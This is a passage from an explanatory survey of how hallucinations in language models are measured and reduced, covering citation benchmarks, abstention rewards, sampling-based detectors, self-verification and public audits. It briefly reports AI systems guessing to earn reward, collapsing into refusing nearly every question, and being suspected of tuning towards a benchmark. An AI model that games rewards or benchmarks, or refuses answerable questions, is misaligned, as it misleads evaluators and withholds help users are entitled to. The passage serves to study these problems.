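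Lewis and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, RAG was right only 11.8% of the time. A system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero, so BART evidently answered some questions from memory. Searching has improved greatly since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, scores 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web.

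A model given the right passage may still not use it. Models combine information from the documents with what they learned in training, and Lewis and colleagues observed this in RAG. As it wrote a clue about Ernest Hemingway, a passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the word "Sun". After that word, no passage had an especially strong influence, and BART could finish the title without any documents. This is harmless when the documents agree with what the model learned, but when they conflict, the answer may reflect the training instead of the documents, a problem that context-aware decoding tries to correct.

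Google's 2025 factuality benchmark includes a grounding test, which measures whether answers keep to a supplied document. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. On questions answered from memory, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 20 points, so knowing more facts evidently does not make a model better at keeping to a document. The grounding score does not distinguish answers that ignored the document from those that misread it or added to it.

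Such failures are also hard to detect automatically. Vectara, a company that has ranked models by faithfulness since 2023, found limitations in existing detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the company's newer judge, a language model that uses human-labeled examples of hallucinations.

### HalluHard and the two kinds of citation error

On well-documented subjects, search now removes most errors. Seven of OpenAI's models had hallucination rates of 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore with browsing off. OpenAI also gives rates with browsing on for five of the seven, and these were 1.0% to 5.7%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a test meant to stay difficult for models with search.

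HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on programming. A second language model generates two follow-up questions based on the replies, so every conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. A judge, also built on a language model, extracts the claims and checks them against the cited sources, using the full text where it can. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 questions each in law, research and medicine and checked up to five claims per reply. In programming, they counted a whole reply as a hallucination if it used a package or function that does not exist.

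Fan and colleagues tested two models both ways. Each cell gives the hallucination rate without search, then with it.

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

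Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. GPT-5.2's rate in law and Claude's in programming rose slightly, but the increases were small enough that they could be due to chance.

The judge looks for two kinds of error. A reference error means the cited work does not exist or its details are wrong. A content error means the cited source does not support the claim. In one content error from the paper, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

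On research questions, search nearly eliminated Claude's reference errors, which fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%. Content errors fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. These figures overlap, because a claim that cites a nonexistent work usually fails on content too. A claim counts as a hallucination if it has either error, so subtracting the reference errors from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a real work which does not support them:

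| Model, research questions | Reference error | Content error | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Search halved the kind of error in the last column for Claude but left it almost unchanged for GPT-5.2, a difference the averages don't show. GPT-5.2 improved almost entirely by citing works that exist.

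Fan and colleagues suggest that titles are easier to get right because they appear all over the web, while a paper's details appear mainly in its full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which may explain much of the gap between their rates. If so, Claude's lower rate reflects its choice of sources as well as how accurately it reported them.

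Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose in later turns wherever the model had to cite sources, but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower.

The judge is less reliable on content than on references. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten replies, and the judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content judgements. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but errors at this rate are unlikely to explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

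### Search agents that abstain

Models do not consistently decline to answer when they cannot find good evidence. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often abstained when asked about invented artworks and papers, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. They suspect that a few traces of a work in the training data can prompt a model to guess without giving it enough information to answer correctly.

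Training can make this worse for search agents, models that search repeatedly and read the results before they answer. Developers usually reward such agents only for correct answers, which encourages guessing after a failed search. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, add a reward for abstaining that varies with the question. They first run an agent without this reward to estimate its chance p of answering each training question correctly. A correct answer then earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention starts at

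1 − p^γ

where γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Estimates of p below 5% count as 5%.

Suppose the agent gets a question right 30% of the time. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.7 points and answering earns 0.3 on average, so the agent should abstain. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.21, so it should answer. In general, the agent should answer if its chance of being right is above 50% when γ = 1, or above about 25% when γ = 0.2. During training, the software also lowers the reward for abstaining when the agent abstains more often than expected, and raises it when the agent does so less often.

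Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia, first on 5,000 examples from a stronger model and then with rewards. They tested it on three sets of questions that each require several facts. The table gives averages over the three sets.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
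| Varies with the question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Varies with the question, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

With γ = 0.2, wrong answers fell by more than a third, while right answers fell by 2.3 percentage points. The fairest comparison is with the fixed reward of 0.2, which led to almost the same share of wrong answers but a share of right answers 4 points lower. Adjusting the reward to the question therefore seems to preserve useful answers. But the evidence comes from one small model, and γ = 0.2 was the best of six values tried on these question sets.

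The experiments also reproduced the collapse into constant abstention that Che and colleagues had studied. When the agent started without the 5,000 examples, a fixed reward of just 0.05 made it decline 99.9% of questions. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had restored refusals in Shi, Zhao and Song's work on mathematics, but here its effect was unpredictable. When these questions made up 30% of the training data, the agent declined 52% of the test questions if it started without the examples and 2% if it started with them.

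An agent trained this way learns to decline the kinds of questions it has usually failed on. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may therefore decline more questions about minority cultures and other subjects that models know less well.

### Support and truth

GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show that an answer can be well supported by a quotation and still be false. Raters who saw each answer with its quotation found 59.3% both plausible and supported. When the same answers were rated without the quotations but with TruthfulQA's reference answers, only 22.2% were truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them, citing a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

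The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were false, so clearer instructions might have closed part of the gap. Menick and colleagues also identify a deeper problem, which is that few web pages deny that a soft drink makes people grow wings, so a system that must quote a source has little to quote for the true answer. Some other true claims can't be supported by a quotation. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require listing the occupations of every president.

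WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their own instructions to prefer trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two systems differed in many other ways. WebGPT still quoted unreliable pages at times, and once answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

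Rewarding a model for convincing references can also teach it to cherry-pick evidence. It might cite one striking study and leave out several that failed to replicate it, and a judge who saw only the quotation would approve. Both teams suggest countering this with debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim.

HalluHard's figures also measure whether sources support a model's claims. A true sentence with the wrong reference counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims were false. Conversely, a model that falsely claimed the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 and cited the tourist leaflet would pass on both reference and content.

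## Experiments that sample repeatedly and have the model check itself

When no document is available to check an answer against, the model's other answers to the same question still give some evidence of whether it is right. If the model has stored a fact firmly, most random samples will contain it. If it is guessing, its probability is spread over several answers, and the samples will disagree. Ten samples that each name a different designer for a footbridge suggest that the model is guessing. Factuality tuning used this agreement between samples as a training reward. The methods below use it, or have the model check its own answer, without changing the weights.

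### Voting over several solutions

Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method samples many solutions to the same problem instead of one and returns the most common final answer, whatever reasoning led to it.

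In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B always took the most likely token, it did not subtract the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions took different steps and both reached 25. Correct solutions all end at the same number, while mistakes can lead to many different ones.

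The table shows accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems, first with a single solution and then with a vote over 40.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | AQuA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% → 7.3% | 12.6% → 19.4% | 23.6% → 26.9% | 10.7% → 15.0% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% → 27.7% | 38.9% → 53.3% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 51.8% → 75.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% → 74.4% | 79.0% → 86.6% | 35.8% → 48.3% | 94.7% → 99.3% |
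| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% → 78.0% | 75.8% → 86.8% | 39.8% → 52.0% | 96.2% → 100.0% |

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that solution, adjusted for length. With this weighting, PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. This was almost the same as with a plain vote, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Agreement between solutions was therefore a better sign of a correct answer than the probability of any one solution.

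A vote helps only on questions where the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose the right answer comes up 60% of the time and a single wrong answer 40%. A vote over 3 samples is right 65% of the time, and a vote over 41 samples about 90%. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the wrong one 60%, the same votes are right 35% and 10% of the time. But if that 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right one almost always wins a vote over 40 samples.

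### Checking each sentence against other samples

Voting requires short answers that software can match. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the same idea to longer text. Their method takes one passage from a model, samples N more from the same prompt, and compares each sentence of the first passage with every sample. In the most accurate version, ChatGPT answers whether the sample supports the sentence. The score for sentence i is

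S(i) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N

where x is 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 for any other reply. If 14 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence about someone's birthplace and the rest support it, the sentence scores 0.7 and is probably false. The method needs only the model's text, so it works on commercial models that hide their probabilities.

To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences for accuracy. They measured how precisely each method picked out the inaccurate sentences, averaged over all possible thresholds. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%, and GPT-3's own token probabilities scored up to 87.5%. These figures look high partly because 73% of the sentences contained an error, so flagging them at random would score 73.0%. On the harder task of picking out the accurate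 sentences, SelfCheckGPT scored 67.1%, compared with 54.0% for token probabilities and 27.0% for chance.

Checking sentences against a real source still worked better than checking them against the model's other samples. When Manakul and colleagues used the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article instead of the samples, the correlation between the passage scores and human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

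### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes. Computed over exact wordings, it exaggerates a model's uncertainty, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different outcomes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, therefore computed it over meanings, in three steps:

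1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a language model that also sees the question.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group.

The main version estimates p from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, which performs about as well, uses the share of samples in each group. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the semantic entropy is

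−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The entropy is 0 nats if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 nats if all ten differ in meaning. A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and arithmetic. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. A classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687 and got worse when the questions differed from its training data.

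To check biographies written by GPT-4, the method turns claims into questions, much as factuality tuning does, and samples three new answers to each question. It identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people.

The grouping step can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the software put the two dates in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) add that the groups can depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. Their method lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and they report that it gives more stable estimates of uncertainty from small numbers of samples.

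### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy, voting and SelfCheckGPT all miss an error that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose a model has learned the common misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital and says so in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten answers of "Canberra". A vote would return "Sydney", and SelfCheckGPT would score the claim as fully supported. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

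Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It often did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors because correct answers vary a little and so look less certain than an error that never changes.

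In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, that stayed the same. Repeated sampling can't detect errors that stay the same, so it misses a larger share of errors as models grow.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on the answering model's activations, then added the activations of a second model reading the same answer. When they tested the classifiers on a different set of questions from the training set, this addition raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

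### Chain-of-verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for catching errors in a model's longer answers. The model writes a draft, writes separate questions to check the draft's claims, answers those questions and then revises the draft.

For example, ChatGPT's list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston, and the revised list left both out. In a similar test, only about 17% of the names Llama 65B listed were correct, but it correctly answered about 70% of the questions about individual names.

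What the model can see while it answers the checking questions affects the result. If the draft is still in its input, it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. The "factored" version therefore asks each question in a separate prompt without the draft. A further version adds a step that explicitly compares each answer with the original claim. These are the results for biographies by Llama 65B, scored with an automatic FActScore:

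| Method | FActScore | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Separate answers and explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

The best version cut false claims per biography from roughly 7.3 to 3.5, while true claims fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. On lists of people from a given city and profession, the share of names that were correct rose from 17% to 36%, but the model also dropped about a third of the correct names. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" worked better than yes-or-no questions, to which the model tended to answer yes whether or not the claim was true.

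The model is still checking itself, so it can confirm a falsehood it has stored. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for specialised fields such as engineering, where a model may lack detailed and current information. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested using retrieved documents to answer the checking questions.

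### The dispute over self-correction

Other researchers had reported that a model could also improve its reasoning by reviewing its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined these claims by having models answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again, without outside feedback. The table gives the accuracy of the first answer and of the answers after one and two reviews.

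| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 75.1% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 38.1% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 91.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 79.5% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 88.0% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 81.5% → 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% → 43.5% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 37.5% → 36.5% |

Every model did worse after reviewing its answers, but all except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so a fall of 2 points is four questions. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test whose wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushed it to choose another option.

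They traced the earlier successes to three features of the experiments:

- **Use of the answer key.** Some studies stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Even blind guessing would improve under this rule, because it protects every right answer and gives every wrong one another chance.
- **Unequal numbers of responses.** In one method, several copies of a model debate their answers. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a simple vote over nine reached 88.2%.
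- **A poor first prompt.** In a writing task with set requirements, the review prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put that information in the first prompt, one attempt scored 81.8, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1.

These findings are compatible with the gains from chain-of-verification. In that method, the model answers questions about separate facts without seeing its draft, and it can improve a list or biography by deleting a doubtful claim, whereas in a mathematics problem it has to replace a wrong answer with the right one. But Huang and colleagues' second criticism also applies to chain-of-verification, because Dhuliawala and colleagues did not compare it with other methods that used the same number of model calls.

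### Self-correction in newer models

By 2026, self-review was more successful on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback. One task was a logic puzzle that required finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. Solutions to it are hard to find but easy to check. Another was the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, where answers are much harder to check.

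| Model | Logic puzzles | Humanity's Last Exam | Exam answers corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 9.0% / 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 11.0% / 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 15.0% / 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 15.5% / 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for puzzles, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 10.6% / 9.3% |

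On the puzzles, the models changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On the exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost as many right answers wrong as it corrected, and only DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved by a statistically significant amount. Review can also make a model change answers needlessly. In Codenames, a word game in which players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

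Self-correction therefore seems to work best where the model can test an answer against explicit conditions. But Stav and colleagues did not compare self-review with voting over the same number of attempts, so some of the gain may come just from having a second try.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning before answering, often review their work without being asked. *First Try Matters* (2025) studied eight such models and found that most of this reflection merely confirmed the model's first answer. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2% of the total. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that when small models, including small reasoning models, correct themselves, accuracy eventually falls as the reasoning gets longer.

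### What the extra computation buys

The methods differ greatly in how much work they need for one question. The counts below follow from the procedures described above, assuming a passage of eight sentences for SelfCheckGPT and ten checking questions for chain-of-verification.

| Method | Work beyond the first answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 39 solutions | PaLM on GSM8K: 56.5% → 74.4% |
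| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 20 passages and 160 support checks | Correlation with human ratings: 0.78, against 0.58 for token probabilities |
| SelfCheckGPT, 4 samples | 4 passages and 32 support checks | Correlation: 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 answers and 18 to 90 judgements of meaning | AUROC: 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over wordings |
| Chain-of-verification | 22 calls, many of them short | FActScore: 55.9% → 71.4% |
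| One self-review | 2 calls | GPT-4 on GSM8K: 95.5% → 91.5% |

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy only flag likely errors. A system still has to withhold the flagged answers or look them up, and conformal factuality is one way to set the threshold.

The first few samples improve accuracy the most. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10 samples, which give most of the benefit. In Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, a vote over three answers raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%, or 2.9 points for each extra answer. Going from three answers to nine added only about 1 point for each extra answer.

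Voting also helps less when a model is usually right the first time. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains in modern models level off early and sometimes reverse with many samples, while the cost keeps rising in proportion to the number of samples. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), which proposes a rival method, voting over three samples cost about three times as much and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on a test of common sense and by 2.5 points on difficult science questions.

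Voting only on the questions where it helps would save computation. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the upper limit of this approach for small models with five samples per question. A perfect method of choosing when to vote would reach 109–174% of the accuracy of always voting, with 23–30% of the computation. Accuracy could rise because the method would skip the questions on which the vote overturns a correct answer.

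No such selector is available, since it would need the correct answers in advance. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two low-compute substitutes on small models and hard science questions: the agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about each token. Neither identified the questions worth voting on. Agreement is more useful when the system may decline to answer. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with that option, comparing just two answers greatly reduced the errors of leading models.

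## Comparisons of finished models and audits of systems in public use

Public chatbots combine many of the techniques described so far, and developers rarely disclose all of them. Tests of these finished systems therefore show how accurate a product is, but not which technique made it accurate. If a new model declines to answer twice as many questions as the old one, the cause could be training that rewarded it for not answering or one extra sentence in its instructions.

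### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes one of the broadest comparisons of what models know and how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the comparison, which used 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The tested models answer from memory.

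The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Those questions include the ones it answered partially, but partial answers do not count as wrong.

Only three of the 2025 models scored above zero on these questions, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models did well because they made few wrong guesses, and OpenAI's and xAI's because they got more answers right.

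### The record in 2026

In March 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record for the lowest hallucination rate. When it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one about one time in five, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. A revised version had a hallucination rate of 17% in a table that Artificial Analysis published that spring. The most accurate model in that table, GPT-5.5, got 57% of the questions right.

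A record low rate means little without the model's accuracy. By August the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not among the three most accurate entries in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The table below therefore tracks leading models and gives both figures. The last column converts the rate into a share of all questions. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy, rate or net score.

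| Date and version | Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | about 40% |
| Early 2026, v1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | about 33% |
| March, v1 | Grok 4.20 | not given | 22% | at most 22% |
| August, v1 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | about 63% | about 22% |
| Autumn, v1 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | about 19% |
| Autumn, v1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 15% | about 7% |
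| Latest, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Latest, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Latest, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | under 49% | 4% | 2–4% |

The figures for early 2026 come from VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, and those for the autumn come from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra's rate as 54%, not 51%, a difference of about one wrong answer per hundred questions.

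Models improved during the year at answering questions correctly and at avoiding wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 gave more correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro and about half as many wrong ones, although its hallucination rate was still above 60%. Argon gave slightly fewer correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro but less than a fifth as many wrong ones, because it declined to answer far more often.

A single score can reveal little about how models differ. Out of 100 questions on the first version, Argon got about 51 right and 7 wrong, and Astra got 63 right and 19 wrong, so subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives both a net score of 44. If each error subtracted two points instead of one, Argon would lead by 37 to 25, and if there were no penalty for errors, Astra would lead by 63 to 51.

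The latest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% between the two versions, but the questions changed, so the fall does not measure progress. Argon's accuracy on the new version must be below 49%, since higher accuracy would have put its net score among the top three.

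Leaked questions do not seem to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' results on its public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. This does not rule out broader tuning towards benchmarks. Tom's Hardware reports that two unnamed sources suspect Argon was tuned this way at the expense of the product.

A developer does have a reason to lower its model's hallucination rate, because both that rate and accuracy count towards Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index. Each once had a weight of 6.25%, but the company says that accuracy now counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. The index still penalises wild guesses, but less than before. For a model with Argon's first results, 51% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, answering one more question under equal weights would raise the index, on average,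 only if the chance of being right were above about 75%. Under the current weights, the threshold is about 55%.

### Developers' own measurements

Companies publish their models' error rates in system cards, documents released with a model. The tests behind these rates can use data that outsiders lack, such as real conversations with users, but the company chooses the questions, the grader and the older model used for comparison.

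OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) reported a setback. It used PersonQA, a set of questions about people with answers in public sources. The hallucination rate rose from 16% for o1, the previous reasoning model, to 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. If both published figures are shares of all questions, they imply the last two columns here:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right, of those attempted |
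|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. The table is consistent with this: for every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less, and said that the causes needed more research. The rise fits Shi, Zhao and Song's finding that reinforcement learning for reasoning can reduce refusals, but o1 was also a reasoning model, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one change in training.

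To measure the factual accuracy of GPT-5 (August 2025), OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. A language model with web access extracted the factual claims from each reply and checked them. GPT-5-thinking's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's. When people checked a sample of the claims, they agreed with the automatic grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that its grader had usually caught errors that the people had missed, but this assessment was not independent.

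Real conversations reflect everyday use better than questions about obscure people do. However, a relative reduction does not show how many errors remain. A 65% cut could take the share of false claims from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test, because they cannot obtain the conversations.

Google's documents for Gemini 4 Argon report fewer hallucinations than before, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger thezvi. Thezvi complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest example in the review concerns sycophancy, not factual errors. Still, readers of any system card should check that it uses the same older model for every comparison.

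### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

Independent auditors can choose their own questions, including ones that matter to the public. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, to questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists looked for factual errors, poor sourcing, opinion presented as fact and missing context.

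They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This figure includes problems other than inaccuracy, though it is often mistaken for the share of answers that were false. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing reference or a link that did not support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. For instance, some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

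Gemini had significant problems, mainly with sourcing, in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share for any other assistant. The average across the four assistants is therefore a poor estimate for any one of them.

The BBC's earlier, smaller audit, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers. The BBC's results in the larger study were better but still poor. The two rounds suggest some improvement, though they cannot show whether it came from better models, better search or changes in how the products display sources.

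Broadcasters have an interest in how chatbots use their journalism, and they may judge attribution more strictly than an ordinary reader. But they also know the stories, so they are better placed than most graders to notice an outdated fact or a distorted quotation.

### Legal research tools

Professional products might do better because they search curated collections instead of the open web. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested this in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They put 202 legal questions to three retrieval-based research tools whose makers had advertised them as avoiding or eliminating invented citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it.

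Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on about 33% and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete because it declined to answer or gave no proper support. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43%, so retrieval seems to have helped. But the tools differed from GPT-4 in other ways too, so this comparison does not measure the effect of retrieval alone.

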